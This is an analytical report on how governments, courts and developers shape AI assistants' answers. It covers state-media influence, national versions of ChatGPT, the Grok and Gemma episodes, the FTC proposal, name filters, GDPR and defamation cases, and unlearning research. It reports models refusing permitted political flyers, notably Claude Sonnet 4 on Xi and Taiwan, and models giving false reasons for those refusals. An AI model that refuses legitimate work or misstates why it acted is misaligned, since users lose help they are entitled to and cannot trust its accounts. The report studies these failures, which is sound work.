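OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They gave five of the companies' models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed typical phrases from the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably seen the material in training.

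To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model that had been trained on little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three versions gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model described it as a democracy.

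This experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that documents added late in training influence a model more. The experiment is mainly useful because it produced a prediction that could be tested on commercial models. The effect was stronger in Chinese than in English, so if state media had influenced ChatGPT and Claude in the same way, their answers about China should also be more favourable in Chinese.

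Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each was originally written in. They chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the question was unrelated to China. An AI judge found the same tendency in newer models, at 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

People who write in Chinese might think better of China even without state media, so the researchers extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. Answers in the national language were most favourable, relative to other answers, where the press was least free. This advantage disappeared or reversed where the press was most free, whereas patriotism alone should have produced it everywhere. The finding is a correlation, and unfree countries differ from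 free ones in other ways, such as how much text exists in their languages. But few other explanations would account for all of the memorised phrases, the retraining experiment and the pattern across countries.

The pattern persists in newer models, according to Good Authority. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, describes tests of models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly with a panel of six AI judges. Unlike the original study, the retest excluded questions that a model refused in either language. The exclusion hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but it matters more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused a third, presumably the most sensitive ones.

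Waight and colleagues disclose on the website that several of them have investments in AI companies or have worked for them, and that one took a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* accepted the paper. These ties are unlikely to explain the finding, because it embarrasses the industry.

### Slanted data, caution or company rules

The *Nature* paper does not explain the Board's results well. The Board asked its questions in English, where the influence of Chinese state media should be weaker. When American models did give opinions, they were often harsh about repressive governments. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of the flyers against Xi, yet only 3% of the opinions it gave about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, compared with 100% of DeepSeek-V3's. A favourable view of Beijing might explain why DeepSeek refused requests, but it does not explain why Claude did.

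The models could also have learned this reluctance from their training data. English-language news contains many reports of people jailed for insulting Thailand's king. A model trained on these reports may come to associate any criticism of him with crime and danger, and journalism about censorship would then have contributed to the model's reluctance to criticise him.

Caution about users' safety, learned in post-training, would produce similar refusals. When Llama 4 Maverick answered questions about whether to support restrictive governments, it never recommended support and nearly always mentioned human rights in its reasoning. But it also told users that there were no good reasons to protest against several of the same governments. Across all ten models, the reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the answers that discouraged protest against restrictive governments, compared with 12% for permissive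 ones. The models' stated reasoning is unreliable, but a model trained to keep users out of trouble would be expected to disapprove of a government while advising against protest.

However, safety cannot explain the whole pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions, although Taiwan strongly protects free speech. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Erdoğan, even though the Board chose Turkey because it punishes such criticism.

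Developers' own rules are a third possible explanation. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests whatever the jurisdiction, which suggests a general policy on political material. A rule that protected Xi but not Trump would be much harder to defend, and nobody has found one. Google's two models also behaved so differently that a single company-wide rule is unlikely. The Oversight Board suspects that weak associations from training data cause some of the differences and that post-training causes the more consistent refusals. Suzor, a member of the Board, adds in *An Export We Don't Want* that poor checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

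Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one detail of a request at a time, as Liu and colleagues did. They could tell the model that the user is an Australian in Brisbane with no family in Thailand. If it then wrote the flyer, concern for the user's safety probably caused the earlier refusal. They could also invent a kingdom and mention in half of the requests that it jails people for insulting the king. No training text describes this kingdom, so if the models refused more often when told about the law, they would be reacting to the law rather than to something they had learned about a particular country.

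In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) remove the potentially harmful task from a sensitive prompt. They reduce the prompt to its topics and ask the model only whether it can answer questions about them. If a model that refuses to write a flyer about the Thai king also refuses to answer questions about the flyer's topics, the danger of distributing flyers cannot be the reason.

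For open-weight models such as Llama, researchers could also compare versions from before and after post-training, if the developer has released both. They could repeat the retraining experiment too, counting refusals instead of favourable answers. For closed models, the best evidence would be the instructions developers gave to the people and software that rated answers, and only the developers can provide those instructions.

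### Recommendations without an order to disclose

The Board calls on developers to disclose government requests at every stage of a model's development. It also wants them to publish a policy for demands that violate human rights law, and to tell users when a legal restriction, company policy, formal request or informal pressure has affected an answer, naming the jurisdiction. It says developers should check whether their models have unintentionally learned restrictive speech laws, correct the problem if so, and document the risks for businesses that build on the models.

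Most of these measures would help little if no government had made a request, because a company cannot disclose a request it never received or notify users of a restriction it does not know about. When Bing hid "tank man" from users abroad, Microsoft could look for a misapplied filter, but a developer whose model picked up a restriction in training may have no filter to find. The recommendation to search for learned restrictions is the most useful in these cases, because a developer can follow it by running the Board's flyer test on each model before release.

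The Board can issue binding decisions on individual posts on Meta's platforms, but it has no formal way to influence the other developers it tested. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Anthropic has separately reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that Anthropic and OpenAI also did not reply to questions about the *Nature* paper.

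Nobody appears to have rerun the Board's requests on newer models and published the results. Developers may have fixed the problem without announcing it, or their latest models may refuse more. Anyone with access to the models could find out, since the Board published the wording of all seven requests.

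## Governments that ask for different answers

No government is known to have requested the refusals that the Oversight Board measured. In other cases, governments have openly asked for different answers, and companies have had to decide how much to concede.

### A national version of ChatGPT

In May 2025, OpenAI launched a partnership programme called OpenAI for Countries, offering to help governments build data centres and to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens", adapted to each country's language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). The company called this democratic AI, which it defined to include preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

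On February 6, 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. The UAE has no political parties, and its cybercrime law criminalizes publishing material that mocks the state or damages its reputation. These restrictions make the UAE a harder test of OpenAI's definition than Estonia, where the company was already piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum.

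The same day, OpenAI published its policy on national versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Under the policy, localisation may change an assistant's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI omits information because of a legal requirement, it will tell the user in that response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI will also mark anything it adds.

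These promises are hard to reconcile. Suppose a student in Abu Dhabi asks about Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist whom the UAE jailed in 2017. An answer that covers his work as an engineer and poet but omits his trial changes the balance of facts, even with a notice underneath. Still, the student would learn from a notice that Emirati law required OpenAI to omit details of a criminal case, and would know there is something to look up elsewhere.

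That would be much more informative than the notice on google.cn:

| | Google.cn, 2006–2010 | OpenAI's promise, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the notice appears | On results pages that had lost a link | In each response that has lost content |
| What it discloses | That some results are missing | The type of information missing |
| Reason given | Local laws, regulations and policies | The rationale for the removal |
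| Material added | Not mentioned | Marked as added |

China tolerated google.cn's vague notice, but a government that commissions its own assistant may be less willing to let it describe each omission to the user.

The promise also has gaps. OpenAI's example concerns legal requirements, so it is unclear whether users would learn about an omission that an official had requested by phone. OpenAI makes the promise for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so it does not clearly cover a chatbot that another company builds with OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's bans on uses such as persecution and mass surveillance apply to every deployment.

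OpenAI has since agreed to supply the models for such products. It signed four deals in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. Under a five-year agreement, G42's subsidiary Inception42 will help supply OpenAI's models to Emirati schools, firms and public bodies. If a school's chatbot left out Mansoor's trial, OpenAI could argue that its policy on ChatGPT did not apply.

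The work already under way is less contentious. Abu Dhabi's government uses OpenAI's models to check permit applications against its regulations, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. A senior official dated the partnership to early 2026 (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). OpenAI does not appear to have released a localised ChatGPT for the Emirati public, so nobody outside the company can yet check its promise against the chatbot's answers.

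If it does release one, it could use an output filter, which can add an accurate notice. A model trained to avoid a subject would have to write its own notice, which could easily be wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's stated reason for refusing to write a flyer against Erdoğan was wrong.

Refusing an Emirati demand would also be expensive for OpenAI, because MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, owns part of the company and G42 is building data centres for it. Google had only a modest share of the Chinese market to lose when it closed google.cn. The permit project already runs on computers inside the UAE. If a public ChatGPT ran there too, the police could demand users' conversations, a risk Google avoided in China by keeping its email service out of the country.

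### Turkey's order against Grok

In July 2025, Grok replied to users on X with vulgar insults about President Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation and asked a court for restrictions under Turkey's internet law, citing a threat to public order. The court granted them on July 9.

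The order concerned particular posts, though some early reports described it as a ban on Grok. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor who tracks internet blocking, identified about fifty of the posts and said that Turkey had become the first country to censor Grok.

Turkey could use its ordinary blocking law because Grok's replies on X are public posts, each with its own web address. The authorities could list the posts as a court lists pages for a search engine to remove, and Akdeniz could count them. If Grok had written the same insults in a private chat, there would have been no address to block, and the court would have had to restrict the whole service or order xAI to change the model.

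xAI did change Grok that week. It deleted offensive posts, said that it would stop hate speech before Grok posted it, and removed a recent instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But Grok had also been praising Hitler, which caused an outcry in many countries, so the Turkish order probably had little to do with these changes. Nor did xAI make its later models shield Erdoğan from criticism in general. Grok 4 Fast refused practically none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks, including those about Turkey.

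### India's advisory of 2024

India's government briefly tried to decide which models the public could use. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies as fascist, but it was more guarded when the user asked the same question about Donald Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an information technology minister, said publicly that the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

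On March 1, weeks before a general election, the ministry sent an advisory to internet platforms. They had to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was still being tested or was unreliable, and to label its answers as possibly unreliable. They also had to make sure their models did not threaten the integrity of elections, and report within 15 days on what they had done.

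The ministry based the advisory on 2021 rules that require platforms to take care over what users post. Platforms that break them can lose their protection from liability for other people's content. But the rules did not mention needing permission to release a model, and Chandrasekhar described the document as advice. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so officials could have applied the advisory to any of them.

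Entrepreneurs and investors objected loudly. Chandrasekhar said within days that start-ups were exempt, and on March 15 the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labels and the wording on elections. Critics could respond so quickly because the ministry had put its demand in writing and the text had become public.

Meanwhile, Google had restricted Gemini's answers about the Indian election. It called this a precaution, and it had already announced similar limits for the American election, so the advisory may not have been the cause. Either way, anyone who asked Gemini about the election got a suggestion to try Google Search.

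In February 2026, India issued binding rules that require platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. The labelling rule doesn't cover written answers. The three-hour deadline leaves companies hardly any time to challenge an order, which gives them another reason to comply first.

### A senator's demand over Gemma

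In the United States, the First Amendment bars the government from ordering anyone to change or remove most kinds of lawful speech. American officials have relied more on threats, purchasing power and consumer law.

In October 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on how the previous administration had pressed technology companies to suppress speech. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, an open-weights Google model, had made up defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained that language models sometimes invent things, she replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." According to Mchangama, who directs the research centre The Future of Free Speech, Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day.

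Google said it had meant Gemma for developers, not for members of the public with factual questions. It may have given way so easily because it therefore lost little by removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Blackburn had a real grievance, but the remedy took the whole model away from the site's users, not just the false stories. Her demand had no legal force, so neither Google nor a user had an order to challenge in court.

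Mchangama sees similar pressure in Europe. In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral gave biased voting advice that favoured parties on the far left and far right. This warning is less troubling than Blackburn's demand because the advice concerned an imminent election and a public warning lets voters judge the matter for themselves. However, the agency that issued it can fine the companies it criticised.

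### The order on "woke AI"

American officials argue that developers themselves distort answers. Their best example is from February 2024, when Gemini drew America's founders and German soldiers of the 1940s as people of various races. Google had tuned the system to show diverse groups and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. The company apologised and suspended the feature.

President Trump cited such images in Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for decommissioning its system. Under guidance issued that December,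 suppliers can show compliance largely through documents, such as descriptions of how they built and tested a model.

The order also lists certain ideas as objectionable, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A rule that singles out one side's ideas is not neutral. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object to the list but accept that the order may be lawful, because a government can generally choose what it buys. The order could still affect private users if a developer found it simpler to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a federal version.

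### Deception or editorial judgment

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then proposed a policy for the whole market, as Trump had told it to do in another order in December 2025. The FTC announced the proposal on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote (FTC, 2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

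The argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains the reasoning. AI companies advertise their products as giving the best answer available, and the FTC cites data suggesting that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. A company that secretly steers answers toward another goal therefore breaks an implied promise. The FTC's examples include changing factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.

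Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could break consumer law. The company's motive would make no difference, and obeying a state law would be no defence. The FTC singled out Colorado's AI law, which it expects to make developers liable for discriminatory outcomes, and argued that federal law probably overrides any state law that requires deception. Honest mistakes would not be violations. A company could steer its chatbot's answers if it told users clearly and prominently, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

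FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) agreed with the FTC that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for medical, legal and financial questions, though others thought the agency should not intervene.

Opponents of the FTC's proposal came from both left and right. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), accused the agency of acting as the "Federal Truth Commission". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the same reasoning could extend to what online platforms treat as true.

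Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a more technical objection, that developers have no undistorted model to go back to. A single statement can be true or false, but a model isn't usable until somebody has made choices about its training data and about which answers people should prefer. An agency that calls one set of choices inaccurate is therefore judging the developer's views. They compared this to ordering newspapers to drop their editorial slant or print a permanent disclaimer. They added that a later FTC could use the same power over answers about vaccines or climate science, and that they would oppose it then too.

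This objection works well against a general standard of accuracy, but less well against a duty to disclose particular omissions. A developer that has instructed its assistant not to mention a massacre can tell users about that instruction without anyone having to define a neutral model. The three groups propose other transparency measures that they think courts would be more likely to uphold.

The FTC's theory, if applied evenly, would also cover censorship on behalf of foreign governments, because it does not depend on motive. When Bing showed Americans no pictures of "tank man" and told them to check their spelling, it misled them about a fact they had asked for. Calvert points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board had measured how often real models declined to criticise repressive governments. The FTC chose to emphasise "equity" and Colorado,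 which supports the critics' suspicion that it would enforce the policy selectively.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until July 31. Spencer Fane's lawyers thought a final version might follow by autumn, but none appears to have been published by early December.

Companies may respond to the proposal anyway. The law firm Spencer Fane suggested that they compare the goals built into their systems with their marketing claims, and another firm, Steptoe, suggested that they consider whether they properly document decisions about steering a model. The three advocacy groups had warned that such a vague text would let officials pressure developers informally. If a company quietly changes its model as a precaution, there will be no enforcement action for a judge to review, and users may never learn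 about the change.

### Models that a government cannot recall

Each of these governments put pressure on a company. The company matters less if people can run a model themselves, which is one argument that assistants will be harder to censor than social media. A social media post is useful only if other people can read it, so users lose their audience when a state blocks a platform, and setting up a private server doesn't bring it back. An assistant can be useful to one person alone. Somebody who has downloaded an open model can ask it about Tiananmen Square offline, and no ministry can make the developer change that copy.

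Gemma is a small example of how hard it is to withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Google took it off AI Studio, but those people could keep using it, and it might still repeat the stories about Blackburn. This difficulty can hinder a person with a justified complaint as well as a censor.

The argument is weaker for current events. A downloaded model has no information about a march that the government banned yesterday unless it can search the web, and the state can still filter the search engine or the network. A state can also obstruct downloads. China has blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, since 2023, although Chinese sites offer many of the same files. Russia already fines people for deliberately searching for forbidden material, so it could presumably punish them for querying a forbidden model.

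Most people will keep using whichever assistant comes with their phone or job. Running a capable open model takes suitable hardware and some skill, and the weights may contain restrictions of their own, as those of the Chinese models do. For now, open models protect people much as VPNs protect them from regional delisting. They work for users who already suspect that something is missing and are willing to take some trouble to find it.

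## Removing a person from generated answers

A search company can hide a page about someone by removing a link, but an assistant that composes an answer from its weights has no link to remove. OpenAI had instead been blocking certain names, as ChatGPT users discovered at the end of November 2024 when they asked about "David Mayer" and ChatGPT stopped with the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

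Typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt triggered the error, even in the middle of a conversation, according to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*. Some users typed a name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, but TechSpot reported that this also failed. The software therefore seems to have checked the model's output as well as the user's input. The model itself could still write the names. Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps, and that developers using OpenAI's programming interface could get answers as usual.

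Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false claim. Turley, an American law professor, also complained that ChatGPT defamed him. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, which was investigating OpenAI. Zittrain helped write the 2002 study of Google's regional exclusions.

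OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. ChatGPT could discuss him again within a day, but the other names still caused errors, according to ZME Science. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name*, suggested that legal risk might explain some of the blocks. OpenAI does not appear to have given a reason for blocking each name.

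A filter like this compares strings of letters, so it cannot distinguish between people named Brian Hood. A student with that name could not get help with his CV, and a user who pasted in a list of conference speakers that included Zittrain would get an error. The filter also blocked accurate answers about the man it protected, such as how Hood had exposed the bribery. Nothing in the error message suggested a legal complaint, so users learned even less from it than from the notice on google.cn.

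### Complaints under European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask them to correct or erase it. In 2024, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for someone. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data, only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

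The group's next case concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*). The story was false but included real details of his life. On March 20, 2025, noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR's accuracy rule (noyb, 2025). Dawn reported that noyb wanted the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune (further train) the model.

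By then ChatGPT had stopped generating the story. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports noyb's explanation that ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and so no longer made up missing information. Holmen still worried that the false information remained in the model. This is hard to check, because the model may never have stored the story. It may have stored a few facts about him and added a crime because news stories that name private people are often about crimes. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision.

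Italy's regulator, the Garante, went further than any other in Europe. It began investigating after press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on March 20, 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days later, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions. One required OpenAI to let people request the correction of false information about them, or its erasure if correction was technically impossible.

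In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not established a legal basis for training on personal data before it launched ChatGPT. It also ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online that would have told Italians about their rights. Neither the fine nor the campaign would have changed ChatGPT's answers about anyone.

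OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On March 18, 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on the first ground, without considering the other nine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, after the alleged violations but before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already over. Colla held that, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, it should have transferred the case to Ireland.

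The judgment therefore left open whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. It also suggests that a company can launch a product across Europe without an office there and, if a national regulator objects, move the case to another European country by opening an office in that country. Cross-Border Data Forum considered an appeal by the Garante a real possibility, but none appears to have been reported.

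### Damages in America, injunctions in Germany

People have also sued over false answers under defamation law:

| Case | False statement | Remedy sought | Latest outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A lawsuit accused a radio host of fraud and embezzlement | Damages | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general had sued a solar company | More than $100 million in damages | Federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026 |
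| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Damages | Judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | Taxpayers' money funded a campaign group | Injunction | Court granted a preliminary injunction in September 2025 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The companies used scams to sell subscriptions | Injunction | Court granted most of it in May 2026 |

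Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary wrongly named Walters as the defendant, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) gives the court's three grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. The first ground would be much weaker if the reader were a landlord who asked ChatGPT about a prospective tenant and believed the answer.

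The solar company's case is different because the company says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, invented the lawsuit. The law firm Quinn Emanuel adds that the overview's cited sources allegedly did not support the statement.

Robby Starbuck, the activist whose complaint about Gemma featured in the Senate hearing, has the best-documented claim that a company knew about the problem. According to Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), he says he first alerted Google's executives on X in December 2023. A Google employee wrote to him the same day, but told him two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent two notices to Google's lawyers in the summer of 2025, then listed 22 further statements from between August and October, including that he had been convicted of assault and had shot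 a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

As a public figure, Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His warnings are useful evidence of this. He also relies on the chatbot's answers, which supposedly included admissions that it was deliberately biased against him and had shown false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could not call the chatbot a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on these answers. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Judge Meghan Adams called the theory of deliberate bias sensational but declined to rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

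Google has the stronger argument, because a chatbot's confession is no more reliable than the false reasons that models gave for their refusals in the Oversight Board's tests. Google's internal records would be much better evidence. The ruling settles little about AI, because Delaware courts require only that a claim be conceivable at this stage, and Google had assumed for its motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory.

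In Germany, claimants can get an injunction without proving fault. In LG Hamburg (2025), the court provisionally barred xAI from spreading a false claim about Campact through Grok's account on X. heise online reported that xAI must now make sure Grok does not repeat the claim.

In the Munich case, LG München I (2026), the court gave much fuller reasons. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publisher.

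Google argued that it was just displaying other people's information, so it had to act only when a violation was obvious. German courts treat ordinary search results this way, since a search engine cannot check every page it finds. The Munich judges held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it evaluated the sources in new words and made claims that none of them contained. Google could also have compared the summary with its sources. Finally, if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because no website had made the false claims.

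The court threatened Google with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and declined to limit the injunction to Germany, but it awarded no damages. Google had shown that the overview had since changed, and that one newer version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges were not satisfied, because Google could not rule out that its software would repeat the old claims. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the ruling is not final and that Google said it would appeal.

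A company can fully comply with an order to remove a link, but it is hard to guarantee that a model will never repeat a claim. Suppose a model repeats the forbidden statement in one answer out of 10,000, and 200,000 people search for the publisher in a year. About 20 people will see the statement, and each time could be a violation. The surest way to avoid a fine is to produce no overview about the publisher. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) expects answer engines to become cautious and stop naming businesses that are easily confused with others. Wu's theory of collateral censorship predicts the same response.

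### What a developer can change

A developer can make a filter more precise than the one that blocked Hood's name. Software first checks whether the draft answer contains the name. If it does, a second model checks whether the draft describes the right person and makes the disputed claim, and the filter replaces the answer only if it does both. This would avoid blocking answers about the student with the same name, but the second model will sometimes be wrong, particularly where the truth resembles the falsehood. For example, a filter for statements connecting Hood with bribery could easily remove the accurate account too.

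If the assistant searches the web, the developer can also exclude a source by setting the search tool to drop a specific page whenever a user asks about a specific person. This works for an old but accurate newspaper article. It would have helped little in Munich, where the cited page was a legitimate warning about somebody else. Removing sources could also make false answers worse, because Holmen's case suggests that a model generates more false claims when it has fewer sources. Adding a reliable page about the person may correct a false answer better than removing pages.

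A developer can remove information from the model itself by deleting every document about the person from the training data and retraining the model from scratch. This is the most reliable way to erase a fact the model learned from those documents, but it is far too expensive to repeat for each request. It also does not address false claims that the model invents. The training data probably contained no document saying that Holmen killed his sons, so there would have been no such claim to delete.

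Machine unlearning tries to get the same result without starting again. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and other examples of what it should keep. In a common method, software adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss on the examples to keep − λ × loss on the examples to forget

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. The software makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text and is meant to preserve everything else. If λ is too low, the model still predicts the unwanted text well, and if it is too high, the model may lose related knowledge or write nonsense.

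Maini and colleagues (2024) built a test for this, *TOFU*, with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, whom no model could have known about beforehand. The researchers trained models on all the authors, used several methods to make the models forget some of them, and compared the results with models that had never seen those authors. None of the methods came close to matching the models that had never seen them.

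Later tests found that information that seems to have been removed from a model can return. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how this rounding affects unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding often erased the changes.

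Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that nobody could have guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it from the weights.

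These experiments matter most for models with open weights, since anyone who downloads one can round its weights or retrain it. Users of a closed assistant can do neither, so hiding a fact from them may be almost as good as erasing it. Newer methods may also do better than those tested in 2024. But a developer that promises a person complete erasure would need to test whether rounding or retraining brings the fact back, because a few questions that fail to retrieve it are weak evidence that it is gone.

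### Whether a delisting reaches Google's AI summaries

No published rule or ruling appears to settle whether a successful right-to-be-forgotten request also applies to AI Overviews. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* does not mention them. *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet from the European Data Protection Board, describes the right in terms of search results.

Suppose Google delists the article about the Lyon baker's bankruptcy. If the overview for her name uses only the filtered results, it should not draw on that article. The bankruptcy could still appear if another page mentions it or if the model retained it from training. Someone who searches for bankrupt bakeries in Lyon might also get an overview that names her. Google could still link to the delisted article for that search, but it is less clear that it should be allowed to write a new sentence about her.

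The Munich reasoning would help her. The right to be forgotten, as *Google Spain* established it, depends on the difference between publishing a page and linking to it. If an overview is Google's own statement, she could argue that Google must correct or erase it, whichever pages it came from. The Munich judges did not consider this argument because the GDPR protects people and the claimants were companies. Researchers could at least find out what Google does now by searching from inside the EU for the names in the articles that the BBC listed as delisted, then reading the overviews.

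### Correcting an answer and telling users

Removing only the false claim that Holmen murdered his children would not harm the public, because nobody has a legitimate interest in reading it. The public loses information when the developer cannot remove the claim precisely and blocks all answers about the person instead. Correction should therefore be the first remedy for false statements. ChatGPT could have answered questions about Hood by saying that he reported the bribery and linking to a reliable account. This would also have protected him better than an error message, which gave people who had read the false story no reason to doubt it.

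True but outdated information is a harder case, because the purpose of the request is to have it withheld. If an assistant said it had left something out about a baker, her customers would become suspicious. An assistant could instead add a general notice to answers about any private person, as Google does on name searches. Users would then know that such answers may be incomplete, but not which ones are.

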